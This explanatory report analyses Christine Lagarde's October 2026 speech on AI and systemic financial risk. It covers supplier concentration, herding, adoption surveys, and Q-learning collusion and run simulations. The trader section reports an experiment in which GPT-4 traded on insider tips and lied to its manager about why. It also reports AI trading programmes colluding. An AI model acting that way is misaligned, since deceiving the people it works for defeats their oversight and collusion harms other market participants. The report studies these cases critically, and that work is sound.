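# Christine Lagarde's October 2026 speech on system-wide AI risk and global cooperation

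## What did Lagarde say on 1 October 2026?

On 1 October 2026 Christine Lagarde, who heads the European Central Bank (ECB) and chairs the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), opened the ESRB's tenth annual conference in Frankfurt with a speech about artificial intelligence in finance. The ECB published the speech as *Where AI risks meet* (2026). She argued that euro area banks have widely adopted AI, that the technology is beginning to act with less human direction, and that the resulting dangers can spread from one firm to many. She said authorities therefore have to anticipate risks to the financial system as a whole, and that they will need partners outside Europe to deal with the most capable models.

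### The speaker and the occasion

Lagarde spoke as Chair of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which listed her among the speakers in that capacity. The post comes with the presidency of the European Central Bank (ECB), and she has held both since November 2019. She practised law for 20 years at the international firm Baker McKenzie. As French minister of economy and finance from 2007 to 2011, she dealt with the global financial crisis, and from 2011 to 2019 she ran the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble. In October 2026 she announced that she would leave the ECB presidency in February, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Lagarde, do BCE, diz que ameaças cibernéticas ampliadas pela IA são sua* (2026). Her successor at the ECB will also take over as ESRB chair.

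The conference marked the fifteenth anniversary of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB). Its title on the ESRB's programme page, *ESRB@15* (2026), continues "may you stay forever young". Central bankers, supervisors and researchers who work on financial stability attend these conferences, so Lagarde could assume that her listeners knew the vocabulary.

They had also heard her on the subject before, at the 2024 conference. In that address, *Technology as a new frontier for macroprudential policy*, Lagarde (2024) observed that policy for the financial system as a whole had traditionally focused on keeping banks stable, particularly by dealing with booms and busts in real estate. The theme that year was new frontiers, and AI and geopolitics dominated the keynote speeches, as Central Banking's *‘Unpredictable’ risk driven by AI, geopolitics* reported.

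### Two institutions and three terms

The ECB is the central bank of the EU countries that have adopted the euro. Its main task is to keep prices stable, and its best-known tool for this is the interest rate. It also directly supervises the most important euro area banks, officially called significant banks. The most widely reported number in the October speech concerns only these banks.

The ESRB, which the EU created after the global financial crisis, oversees the financial system as a whole rather than supervising individual banks. It covers investment funds, insurers and markets as well as banks, across the entire EU, including countries that don't use the euro. According to Central Banking, it works closely with the Eurosystem (the ECB and the national central banks of the euro countries), the European Commission, and national banking and market authorities. It can issue warnings and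 recommendations but cannot order anyone to act.

The ESRB exists to watch for systemic risk, the risk that disruption in the financial system spreads widely enough to damage the economy. The failure of one firm does not have to be systemic. If a small lender closes, an insurance scheme can repay its depositors, and households elsewhere may never hear of it. But if payments stopped working across a country for a week, shops and employers would feel it at once, even if every bank remained solvent.

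Each of these situations has its own kind of oversight. Microprudential supervision aims to keep individual financial firms sound. Supervisors check, for example, whether a bank has enough capital to absorb its losses or whether its computer systems could withstand an attack. Macroprudential policy aims to keep the financial system as a whole stable, so policymakers examine what many firms have in common and how trouble at one would spread to others. Lagarde's speech concerns macroprudential policy, though much of her evidence is about what individual firms and AI models do.

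### From adoption to three risks

Her argument starts from how common AI has become. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reported that nearly nine in ten significant banks already use generative AI, which produces text, computer code or images on request. The figure includes any use, so a bank whose staff draft letters with generative AI counts the same as one that has built it into its risk department. The newspaper also mentioned a recent survey in which seven in ten firms in the EU's securities markets expected to increase their investment in AI.

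Lagarde conceded that most current uses of AI involve limited autonomy, but she was concerned about the arrival of AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with limited human direction. A bank employee who asks a model to summarise a loan file still decides about the loan, whereas a fund manager who gives an agent a goal and a set of limits may leave it to choose the trades. Lagarde said that agents were beginning to take on more of this discretion, both in trading strategies and in the search for weaknesses in the systems that trading depends on. The shift is at an early stage. In a survey from this year that she cited, 5% of asset managers said they gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades.

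Lagarde said this growing autonomy creates three risks, according to *ECB Başkanı Christine Lagarde’dan yapay zeka uyarısı*, a report by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı. Agents that act without human oversight could amplify market shocks and distort or manipulate prices. They could also find and exploit cybersecurity flaws faster than defenders can respond. Finally, rising geopolitical tension could abruptly cut Europe off from the most advanced models, which companies develop mainly in the United States and China.

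The geopolitical risk is harder to derive from autonomy than the other risks are. It does not arise from autonomy itself, because a government can cut off access to a simple chatbot as easily as to an agent. But autonomy makes losing access more disruptive, since a firm that has handed a task to an agent may no longer have the staff or procedures to do the work by hand.

Lagarde presented this last risk as already real on a small scale. 24hod.sk's *Európa potrebuje vlastnú umelú inteligenciu, varuje Christine Lagardová* (2026), a Slovak agency report, reports her saying that the question of who controls access to the models had stopped being hypothetical that summer. She was referring to American export restrictions in June on two models from the AI company Anthropic, and to the vetting of customers for another model from its competitor OpenAI.

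### The meaning of the title

Lagarde asked her audience what would happen once nearly every institution depended on a few AI models, or on the companies that develop them, to adjust its trading strategies or find vulnerabilities in its own systems. Losing access could then be highly destabilising, she said, according to ПРАЙМ's *Глава ЕЦБ предупредила о риске потери доступа к ИИ в Европе* (2026), a Russian news agency report that relays Bloomberg. In that scenario, the trading desk and the security team rely on the same few models, and a foreign government can decide whether either may use them. The speech's title refers to where risks meet, and the most natural reading is that the three risks meet in this shared dependence.

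Suppose a hundred banks use the same model for both trading and security. If the model misinterprets news, all of them may sell the same assets within minutes. If its developer's country restricts exports, the banks lose their trading and security tools at the same time, while attackers with access to a comparable model can keep using it. A regulator who examined only trading or only security would miss the other risk.

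Lagarde illustrated the risk with a 2024 incident that did not involve AI. A faulty software update from CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, crashed computers around the world. Airlines cancelled flights and banks' systems went down. She used the episode to show what concentration can do. The affected firms had made a reasonable choice of supplier, but so many had chosen the same one that its mistake reached them all.

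The title also suits the speech's audience, a board responsible for the stability of the whole system. Market authorities follow trading, security agencies follow attacks, and trade ministries follow export controls, but the board is one of the few public bodies with reason to consider all three together.

### What she took from others

Lagarde attributed much of the detail in her speech to other people's work. On market risk, she relied partly on the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee, a panel of outside experts, which has warned that firms with similar AI models could react to a shock in the same way and reinforce the movement in prices. She also cited two studies of simulated trading. In one, a model acting as a trader used inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager. In the other, AI trading programmes learned to collude without communicating.

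On the cyber risk, she cited tests in which the latest frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack. Models from late 2025 could complete only some of them.

Press accounts differ on one of the cyber claims. According to The Brussels Times, the ESRB warned that the time between the first use of a flaw and widespread automated attacks could fall from weeks to hours as AI advances. Anadolu Ajansı reports Lagarde herself as saying that AI has already caused this drop. The Brussels Times is more specific about the claim's source, so it makes more sense to treat the claim as an ESRB forecast than as a measurement by Lagarde.

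The survey of asset managers and the simulations that Lagarde cited report findings. The ESRB's warnings are judgements about the future, and because she chairs the ESRB, she was restating her own institution's position when she cited them. The central inference, that growing autonomy and shared dependence together endanger the whole system, was her own argument.

### What she asked for

Lagarde's first request was that policymakers anticipate risks to the entire financial system so that finance can use AI safely. She said that most AI in finance still has little autonomy, so she was asking authorities to prepare for a problem before it appears in banks' losses. She also said that the growth of AI was already testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across many institutions.

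Lagarde also repeated the ESRB's call for financial firms and authorities to review and update the protection around critical systems, because frontier models change the threats those systems face. Under the same call, authorities would check that each firm is ready to react quickly, and that firms cooperate against attacks that could hit many of them. At a banking congress in Frankfurt on 20 November, Lagarde said that cyber threats, strengthened by increasingly sophisticated agents, might be the biggest immediate challenge for finance, Folha de S.Paulo reported.

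Lagarde also asked Europe's political leaders to develop the continent's own AI capabilities and make it an integral part of the technology's supply chain, so that nobody elsewhere could cut off tools on which its financial resilience depends. She expected access to frontier models to become a fundamental question of national security, according to ABC Color's *Lagarde* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE. Two weeks earlier, she had warned that Europe must build its own AI or risk being cut off, as Stan (2026) reported in *Lagarde*, an article for the technology news site The Next Web.

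Lagarde's broadest request was for governments to cooperate. She called the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, an important step, but said that increasingly powerful frontier models would require global cooperation. She invoked physicist Stephen Hawking's image of a race between the power of technology and the wisdom to use it, and cited Cold War limits on nuclear weapons as proof that rivals can agree on restraint while still competing. The Next Web had reported a similar appeal in June in *ECB’s Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026).

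Lagarde said it would be short-sighted for the United States, which leads in AI, to see a global agreement as a means of slowing it down. She appealed to shared interests, arguing that every country has critical systems to protect and none gains if malicious actors obtain the technology.

Lagarde's industrial and diplomatic requests both respond to Europe's dependence on foreign AI. European models would give banks an alternative if a foreign supplier withdrew, and Europe could begin to build them without anyone's consent. But they would not prevent an attacker from using a powerful model built elsewhere. Lagarde needed an agreement with the countries where the developers are to address that risk, and neither the ECB nor the ESRB can conclude one.

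## Why can the financial system be at risk when every firm looks safe?

Lagarde's call to anticipate risks to the whole financial system rests on a theory that predates modern AI. The classic statement of that theory is *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation* (2003) by Claudio Borio, then an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Borio argued that supervisors who examine firms one at a time can miss the most dangerous risks, because firms that act together change the market they all operate in.

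### Risks that firms create together

A microprudential supervisor takes market conditions as given. The supervisor might ask how a bank would cope if house prices fell by a fifth, and treats the fall as exogenous, meaning that it comes from outside the banks. A macroprudential authority also has to ask whether the banks' own lending pushed house prices up, and whether their efforts to protect themselves would push prices down further. Borio held that risk to the financial system is partly endogenous, meaning that the participants help to produce it.

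He gave the example of a firm that expects trouble, so it tightens its lending standards and sells assets. This is prudent, and a supervisor might well approve. But if every firm does it, credit becomes scarce and asset prices fall, so each firm faces more risk than before. In a later paper, Borio attributed financial crises partly to such fallacies of composition, in which people assume that what works for one will work for all.

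Borio compared the financial system to an investor's portfolio in which each institution is one security. A macroprudential authority works from the top down. It decides how large a loss on the whole portfolio is acceptable, then sets each institution's requirements according to how much that institution adds to the portfolio's risk. A microprudential supervisor works from the bottom up, setting requirements by each institution's own risk and ignoring whether institutions would lose money at the same time. This supervisor would treat two equally risky banks the same, whereas the macroprudential authority would be stricter with the bank whose losses tend to coincide with those of other institutions.

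Borio rejected the microprudential view that a financial system is sound if, and only if, every institution in it is sound. Not every institution has to be sound, because a system can lose a weak bank, or even a group of banks, without much harm to the economy. And a system of sound institutions can still be unsound, because firms can protect themselves in ways that hurt one another.

### How trouble reaches many firms

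The simplest reason is common exposure, which means that many firms depend on the same asset, model, software or supplier. Borio considered common exposure to the wider economy the main cause of the costliest crises, including those in the Nordic countries and Japan around 1990. In a typical boom, credit is easy, asset prices rise, and banks across the country base their lending on those prices. The usual indicators of risk then look reassuring. Banks set aside little money for bad loans, and investors demand little extra return for lending to weaker borrowers. In some booms, these indicators looked best near the peak, when the danger was greatest in hindsight. A supervisor who compared each bank with its peers would have found nothing unusual, because they were all making the same kinds of loans.

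Borio thought this could happen without bankers being foolish. A manager who held back during a boom would certainly lose market share, with only a distant hope of regaining it in a slump.

Herding, in which many market participants make the same trade at the same time, can turn a small loss into a large one. Suppose a fund owns shares worth €100 million, has borrowed €90 million to buy them, and must keep its own money at 10% of its assets. If the shares fall by 2%, its holdings are worth €98 million and its own money shrinks to €8 million. That supports only €80 million of assets, so the fund has to sell €18 million of shares. One fund can do that without moving the market, but if many funds hold the same shares on similar terms, their sales lower the price again and the new losses force more selling. Economists call this a fire sale. Every fund is obeying its limit, and a fund that refused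 to sell would breach it without stopping the fall.

Trouble can also pass directly from one firm to another, a process known as contagion. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee, describes two simple patterns. In a chain, each institution has lent to the next, so a default causes losses all along the line. In a hub-and-spoke network, many small institutions depend on a large central one and come under stress when it does. Real networks are more complicated, which makes it hard to know in advance who will lose money.

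Loss of confidence can spread between firms with even less of a physical link. Banks fund loans that take years to repay with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. Depositors normally regard their money as safe, so they don't examine their bank's condition. If something makes them doubt its safety, they withdraw it, and the bank cannot turn its loans into cash fast enough to pay everyone. Depositors at other banks may then worry too. Cecchetti and colleagues describe this as a change in information sensitivity, meaning that people suddenly care about news they used to ignore.

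### Ten banks and one supplier

A small calculation shows how a common exposure can escape checks on individual firms. Suppose ten banks each have a 2% chance of a serious outage in any year, and the outages are independent, so that trouble at one bank makes trouble at another no more likely. The chance that exactly *k* banks have an outage is

C(10, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* banks out of ten. Adding up the results for five to ten banks gives about 0.0000007, or 7 in 10 million.

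Now suppose that all ten banks depend on one AI supplier, that the supplier has a 2% chance of failing each year, and that nothing else causes outages at the banks. Each bank still has a 2% chance of an outage each year. But a supplier failure takes down all ten banks, so the chance that five or more go down together is also 2%. That is about 27,000 times the chance if the banks' outages were independent.

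Both systems average 0.2 outages a year, so the average doesn't distinguish them. Past records could even mislead, because the more dangerous system would usually look calmer. Ten independent banks would get through a year without any outage about 82% of the time, while the banks with a shared supplier would do so 98% of the time.

The example leaves out partial dependence and backups, which both matter a great deal. The table shows the effect of adding them one at a time.

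| Arrangement | Each bank's yearly risk | Chance that five or more banks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent banks | 2% | 0.00007% |
| All ten depend on one supplier | 2% | 2% |
| The supplier accounts for half of each bank's risk | 2% | 1% |
| Four banks depend on the supplier, six are independent | 2% | 0.2% |
| All ten depend on the supplier, but each has its own backup that works nine times out of ten | 0.2% | 0.003% |

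Backups help most, making each bank ten times safer and cutting the chance of a joint failure from 2% to about 3 in 100,000. That is still over forty times the figure for the independent banks in the first row, even though each independent bank is riskier. The calculation assumes that the backups fail independently. If they all ran on the same cloud service, they could fail together, and much of the benefit would disappear.

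The example also simplifies by counting outages in the same year, although independent outages would rarely fall on the same day. It treats every bank as equally important and leaves out how long outages last. It also assumes that the supplier is no more reliable than the banks' own systems. A specialist might fail only 0.5% of the time, which would make each bank four times safer. Every bank would then have a good reason to sign the contract, but the chance of a joint failure would still be thousands of times higher than with separate systems.

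### What AI adds to these mechanisms

In a report published by the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee on 4 December 2025, Cecchetti and colleagues asked which features of AI could set off or strengthen mechanisms like these. They matched eleven existing features of AI against five sources of systemic risk. The sources are common exposure, links between firms, the mismatch between quick withdrawals and slow loans, a lack of substitutes for critical services, and heavy borrowing, which amplifies booms and busts.

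Model uniformity is the feature closest to the ten-bank example. If many institutions use the same model or data source, a flaw or a corrupt update could make them all go wrong at once. According to the paper, conventional stress tests capture this poorly because they map what banks owe one another. Two banks that have never lent to each other would look unconnected on such a map even if the same model made both banks' lending decisions.

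Firms that buy AI models from competing developers could still act alike if the models had learned from much the same data. At the ESRB's 2025 conference, the BIS economist Leonardo Gambacorta (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, distinguished herding on data from herding on models and on algorithms. He also pointed to the American stock market crash of 1987 as a precedent. Many large investors then used portfolio insurance, a strategy that required selling as prices fell. Its rules were simple and well understood, but prices fell further because many investors followed them at once.

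Shared data could also lead firms to make the same mistake. AI models learn from past data, which contains few extreme crises, so they may underestimate the chance of one. If many banks made this mistake, they would take too much risk in the same places and all discover the problem when the same bad news arrived.

Many firms depend on the same few AI suppliers because few companies can afford to develop the underlying models. If a supplier gets into difficulty, its customers may find it costly to switch. The difficulty could be legal as well as technical. Cecchetti and colleagues mention unresolved lawsuits over the use of copyrighted material to train models. A court ruling that disabled a major provider could leave its customers without a substitute.

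To explain how AI might affect confidence, the paper cites behavioural experiments in which people who knew that advice came from an AI system followed it too readily, even when it went against other available information and their own interests. Other studies found that people abandon an algorithm faster than a human adviser after seeing it make a mistake. These habits could lead firms to build up large positions on a model's advice, then rush to unwind them when someone finds a flaw in the model. However, the experiments concern individuals, and a bank with a risk committee may be slower both to trust a model and to drop it.

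Other features make existing mechanisms harder to see or stop. Faster reactions leave less time to interrupt a wave of selling. Opaque systems can hide how much firms depend on one another, as happened with the American insurer AIG before 2008. Its trading partners could not see how many others were exposed to it, and when it got into trouble, they rushed to close their positions.

The report concludes that difficulty in monitoring AI can worsen all five sources of systemic risk, while concentration and model uniformity can each worsen four. It acknowledges that these counts do not measure severity, since a feature that affects two sources could be more dangerous than one that affects four. It also calls its list of features "speculative and ultimately incomplete". The report explains what could go wrong but does not estimate how likely each outcome is.

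### What the committee's report proposes

Economists usually justify regulation by pointing to harm that people cause others without compensating them. For example, a bank that chooses the same supplier as nine other banks gets a low price and good service, but doesn't compensate the rest of the economy for the added danger if all ten fail together.

Cecchetti and colleagues nevertheless consider financial authorities' existing tools "likely sufficient" if they are adjusted. Banks might need more capital to absorb losses from cyberattacks and other operational failures, and more cash or easily sold assets in case depositors withdraw their money faster. Supervisors could demand extra capital from a bank that uses AI carelessly. Authorities could also apply circuit breakers, which halt trading on exchanges when a price moves too far, more widely. In a crisis, central banks might have to lend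 much more quickly and to a broader range of institutions.

Some of the proposals concern incentives and information. Labels could tell customers when and how a financial product uses AI. Firms that use AI might have to prove they understand it well enough, much as bank managers have to prove they are fit for their jobs. AI providers might have to bear part of the losses when their systems cause harm, although according to the paper, legal responsibility would first have to be clear. Another proposal is for market authorities to review the rules on insider trading, which were written for human traders.

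The paper recommends that supervisors have more skilled staff and computing power, and ideally their own AI systems, so that they do not depend on the companies whose products they are examining. Because this would be expensive, the paper suggests that EU authorities pool their resources. It also recommends that departments responsible for financial stability take charge of AI, so that it is not left to the IT department alone.

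The proposals fit some mechanisms better than others. Capital helps a bank survive a loss, and a trading halt can interrupt a fire sale, but neither restores a service when a shared supplier fails. In her 2024 address to the ESRB, Lagarde warned that larger buffers are not always the right answer to technological risk and that past tools may no longer be enough. Cecchetti and colleagues are generally confident in existing tools, but they too write that supplier concentration, model uniformity and a rise in cyberattacks may require fundamental changes beyond the current framework. They also note that the EU's macroprudential authorities have no remit to regulate AI providers, so another body would have to impose the rule on sharing losses.

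### Could AI make the system safer?

A sceptic could object that the ten-bank example uses the wrong starting point, because real banks were never independent. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that risk managers learn the same theories from the same textbooks. Four companies already supply more than half the market for financial risk management systems, and three supply over 60% of the market for financial reporting and analytics software. AI will increase herding only if it makes firms' decisions more alike than they already are. If banks adapted models to their own customers and data, their judgements might differ more from one another than they do with today's standard software.

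Language models can also answer the same question differently on different occasions, but this random variation need not make their judgements independent. Cecchetti and colleagues report that many AI tools favour 7 when users ask for a random number between 0 and 10. A hundred trading systems could likewise differ in detail and still tend towards the same trades. Customising the models would help more, but they may still share a foundation, since Gambacorta found market concentration at every layer of the AI supply chain. Models that anyone can download and modify might reduce this dependence, though authorities would find them harder to track.

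Another argument for optimism is that AI may help firms manage risk, and safer firms often make for a safer system. AI can search far more data than a human analyst and apply a precise instruction more consistently, and it may help banks imagine extreme scenarios that are missing from their records. Cecchetti and colleagues cite research by Jón Daníelsson and co-authors, who found AI well suited to exogenous risk, such as fraud and ordinary loan defaults, where it can learn from many repeated events and pursue a clear objective. But a market-wide crisis is rare, and its course depends on how everyone else reacts, so better tools for managing exogenous risk do not necessarily help in a crisis.

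The most practical objection is that good rules for individual firms already deal with much of the problem. In the ten-bank example, a supervisor who required every bank to have a backup would cut the chance of a joint failure by a factor of about 600, without any theory of the system. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, sets information technology risk rules for financial firms and their critical suppliers. Lagarde called it microprudential legislation, but said the technology firms it covers may be systemically important. Borio, too, described his two perspectives as black and white in a world of greys. Even in 2003, banking supervisors routinely looked for concentrations of risk across institutions.

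Rules for individual firms have a limit, though, because a bank can test its own backup but cannot easily find out whether its competitors rely on the same one. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Sarah Breeden (2026) called stronger defences at individual firms "essential, but not enough". She wanted authorities to assume that disruption at many firms at once is more likely. She also asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during an outage, as in a Ukrainian programme that began in 2022. No bank could arrange that alone, and its supervisor would need to know which other banks were likely to still be working.

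So far, the evidence is stronger for the danger of a shared supplier than for the danger that AI will cause destabilising herding. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 hit over eight million Windows devices at once, according to Lagarde, although the disruption was short. Cecchetti and colleagues note that flash crashes, which are sudden price falls often linked to automated trading, have had limited effects, with prices soon recovering. Breeden said trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but warned that this could change quickly.

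## Could AI agents destabilise financial markets?

AI agents could plausibly amplify market shocks and distort prices, the first risk Lagarde raised, but few firms yet give AI the authority to do so. In the surveys she cited, firms mostly use AI for research and office work. Her evidence on what agents might do with more authority comes from two simulations, which concern dishonesty and collusion rather than crashes. A third simulation, by economists at the ECB and elsewhere, is more relevant to her worry about market shocks.

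### How much authority AI has now

Lagarde's figure for autonomy, 5% of asset managers, almost certainly comes from the consultancy Mercer, whose wording is nearly identical. Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers worldwide in February 2026 (*AI is boosting asset managers’ investment operations*, 2026), so 5% is six or seven firms. Even if Mercer had picked its respondents at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 11%.

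The question also covered "autonomous or semi-autonomous" authority over recommendations as well as trades, so a firm whose AI suggests stocks for a manager to approve could count the same as one whose AI buys them unaided. The share of firms that let AI trade alone is therefore probably below 5%. But the survey counted firms rather than the money they manage, and one very large firm among those six or seven could affect markets more than dozens of small ones.

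Mercer's *Moving Beyond the AI Pitch*, an investor guide to the same survey, puts the share of firms that use AI in decision-making at 6%, a difference of one or two firms. Managers most often used AI to generate ideas, process unusual data and look for market trends. Far fewer had built it into how they choose portfolios or execute trades.

Almost all of them (91%) planned to use AI more in the following 12 months, though they could do that without giving it more authority. Only 8% had seen a measurable improvement in investment returns, so the rest have little reason yet to hand decisions over to AI. Some share Lagarde's concern, with 24% naming risks to the whole system, such as herding, among the largest blind spots in regulation.

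Her other figure, that seven in ten firms in EU securities markets expect to invest more in AI, appears to come from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) presents a survey from the third quarter of 2025 with 728 responses. Half of the firms planned to increase their investment by 2027, a fifth planned to maintain it, and 30% did not know. The same presentation later gives the share planning an increase as 70%, as does Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized* (2026) in its summary of ESMA's article on the survey. The figures agree if the 70% excludes the firms that did not know, in which case "seven in ten" describes only the firms that had a plan.

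The sample does not reflect European finance well. Portugal and Malta supplied 319 of the responses, compared with ten from Germany and five from Luxembourg, the EU's largest centre for investment funds. A third of the firms had ten or fewer staff. Chmiel (2026) noted in *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* that participation was voluntary and that ESMA cautioned that the results did not necessarily represent all EU securities firms.

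Small firms probably pull the adoption figures down. Among firms with more than 250 staff, 96% used AI or planned to, whereas 65% of the smallest firms were neither using AI nor developing a use for it. The French markets regulator found much wider adoption in a separate study with ESMA, which had 100 responses. In that study, 90% of the financial service providers said they used AI or would soon (AMF, 2026).

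How firms use AI matters more for market stability than how much they spend on it. The firms in the EU survey described 836 uses, and 87% were internal, such as drafting, translating and writing code. Only ten involved algorithmic trading and three high-frequency trading, in which computers trade within fractions of a second. Chmiel reported that ESMA asked each firm for at most three principal uses, so the list may miss some. But a firm that had handed its trading to AI would surely have mentioned it.

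ESMA classed 17% of the uses as agentic and 5% as highly autonomous, with no human in the loop. The match with Mercer's 5% is a coincidence, because Mercer counted firms rather than uses of AI. ESMA's 5% is also not specific to trading and could include, for example, systems that sort incoming documents.

All of this seems to contradict an estimate that algorithms based on machine learning generate 60–70% of equity trading volume in the United States and other major markets, which Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) cite in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, an ECB research bulletin. Part of the gap arises because the sources count different things, since a few fast trading firms can account for much of a market's volume. Firms may also not think of trading software they have run for years as AI.

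The estimate does show that markets already depend on software that trades without a person approving each order. Much of this software has a narrow job, such as splitting a large order into smaller ones so that it moves the price less. Lagarde was concerned about systems with wider discretion, which might choose what to buy and why. The ECB returned to the subject on 18 November 2026, seven weeks after her speech, when it published *Financial stability implications of AI adoption* (Weistroffer, 2026), a special feature that covers both the financial industry and the wider economy.

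### A simulated trader that hid its reasons

The Brussels Times described the two experiments in Lagarde's speech without naming the researchers. The first closely matches one in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, a 2023 paper by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception.

The researchers gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, the role of an autonomous stock trader at a fictional company. It could read messages, look at market information, place trades and write private notes. They put it under pressure. The company was doing badly, the manager wanted better results, and the model's search for promising trades had failed. A colleague then passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading.

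GPT-4 often bought the shares anyway. It consistently hid the real reason from its manager and gave an innocent one, such as market trends. Nobody had told it to break the rule or to lie. The researchers also tested how its behaviour changed when they varied the set-up, for example by removing the private notes, reducing the pressure, or changing the instructions or the apparent risk of getting caught.

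The experiment showed that a model trained to be honest could deceive the person it worked for without being told to. The researchers built only one scenario, in which cheating was tempting, so the results do not show how often this would happen at a real firm. GPT-4 is also now several generations old. Apollo Research reported in December 2024 that later models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could also deceive in pursuit of a goal, but most of those tests did not involve trading, and newer models have since replaced these too. Neither set of tests measured how often the models that firms might use in 2026 would engage in insider trading.

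Systemic risk would require more than one dishonest AI trader, which is a problem for its employer and market regulators. Human traders have broken the same law for decades. The danger would grow if many firms used the same model and came under pressure together, as they would in a bad quarter for the whole market. Models that followed the rules in calm conditions might then begin to break them at the same time.

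Concealment would make this harder to notice. The manager in the experiment could not have learned the truth from the model's report, but the researchers learned it by reading the model's private notes. A firm that kept and checked such notes might catch similar behaviour if the model wrote down its real reasons.

### How trading programmes can learn to collude

The second experiment matches *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025) by the economists Dou, Goldstein and Ji. They simulated a market in which several AI traders knew something about an asset's true value. Other participants bought and sold for unrelated reasons, and a market maker, the dealer who takes the other side of trades, set the price. The AI traders could not send each other messages, but they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have by competing.

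Suppose two traders both know that a share is too cheap. They can make more profit if both buy cautiously, because aggressive buying would quickly push up the price. The following profits are invented for illustration.

| | B trades cautiously | B trades aggressively |
|---|---|---|
| **A trades cautiously** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 13 |
| **A trades aggressively** | A earns 13, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

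In a single round, A does better by trading aggressively whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 7 each, although they could have had 10 each. Human traders might avoid this by agreeing to hold back, which would usually be illegal. Programmes can learn to hold back through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and repeats those that have brought high rewards.

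Dou, Goldstein and Ji used a simple kind called Q-learning. The programme keeps a table with an estimated value, *Q*, for each action in each situation. After every trade it adjusts the entry for what it has just done:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × best *Q*(*s′*) − old *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action, *r* is the profit and *s′* is the next situation. The term best *Q*(*s′*) is the highest value in the table for *s′*. The learning rate, α, sets how far one result can move the estimate. The discount factor, γ, sets how much future profit counts, from 0 (not at all) to nearly 1 (almost as much as profit today).

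Now let each programme see whether the last price movement was small or large. Collusion can then develop in the following way.

1. Both programmes start by trading almost at random, which fills their tables with rough estimates.
2. After a large price movement, the other programme is often trading aggressively. Caution then earns 4 and aggression earns 7, so each learns to respond to a large movement with aggression.
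3. After a small movement, one of them occasionally tries an aggressive trade. It earns 13, but it also moves the price, and the other responds aggressively in the next round. Profits fall to 7.
4. The formula carries those lower profits back to the entry for the trade that caused them. Aggression after a small movement gradually looks less attractive.
5. As the programmes experiment less, both settle on caution, and each would respond to a large price movement with aggression.

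With γ at 0.95, staying cautious forever is worth 10 / (1 − 0.95) = 200. An aggressive trade that sets off permanent competition is worth 13 now plus 0.95 × 7 / (1 − 0.95) later, or 146 in total. In this example, the programme does better by staying cautious whenever γ is above 0.5. Both programmes can do this without any notion of an agreement, using only the information in the price.

The programmes can also get stuck trading aggressively, because if both always do so, neither gains by becoming cautious alone. The arithmetic therefore shows only that collusion can last once it exists. Dou, Goldstein and Ji needed simulations to find out whether programmes that began with no strategy would learn to collude, and the programmes did.

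This first route depends on a fairly clear price signal. If many other people are trading for their own reasons, a programme cannot detect whether its rival or somebody else moved the price, and the threat of retaliation weakens. But the economists found a second route that still works in noisy markets, which they called "artificial stupidity".

Suppose cautious trading reliably earns 8, while aggressive trading earns either 30 or −10 with equal probability, an average of 10. A programme starts with the correct estimate of 10 for aggressive trading and has a learning rate of 0.2. If future rounds are ignored, one loss lowers that estimate to 6, below the 8 from cautious trading. If the programme has stopped experimenting, it will never trade aggressively again, so the estimate will stay too low. A lucky gain would make the estimate too high only temporarily, because the programme would keep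 trading aggressively and later results would correct it.

If all the programmes have this bias, they all become too cautious, which raises their profits much as a cartel would. A regulator who searched for threats and punishments would not find them, because the programmes are not retaliating against each other.

Both cases harm the other participants and make prices less informative. When informed traders hold back, prices reflect less of what they know, so investors and companies have a worse guide to what an asset is worth. This supports Lagarde's claim about distorted prices more than the one about amplified shocks, since a market can be uncompetitive for years without crashing. A sudden return to aggressive trading might make prices jump, but the experiment's main result is a steady transfer of money to the programmes' owners.

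### Would AI investors run together?

Anand and colleagues tested something closer to a financial crisis. Their AI agents owned shares in a simulated investment fund and independently decided whether to redeem them (ask for their money back). The fund would fail whatever the agents did if its investments were very weak, but could survive even if every agent redeemed when its investments were strong enough. Between those levels, its survival depended on how many agents redeemed, so each had to guess what the others would do.

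The Q-learning agents all redeemed, even when the fund was strong enough that none had a reason to. This came from the same kind of learning error that produces cautious traders. Redeeming brought a small but certain payment, while staying sometimes brought nothing. Each bad experience lowered the value an agent gave to staying, until it no longer chose to stay. Economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

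Like the colluding traders, these agents acted alike without communicating. Collusion makes its participants richer, but the run on the fund left these agents worse off than if they had stayed invested.

Agents that used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, never redeemed when the fund was strong. When the fund's strength was in the middle range, they were unpredictable. Some predicted that the others would stay and some predicted that they would leave, although the agents were identical and had the same instructions. Economic theory allows either outcome in that range, and the instructions did not favour either.

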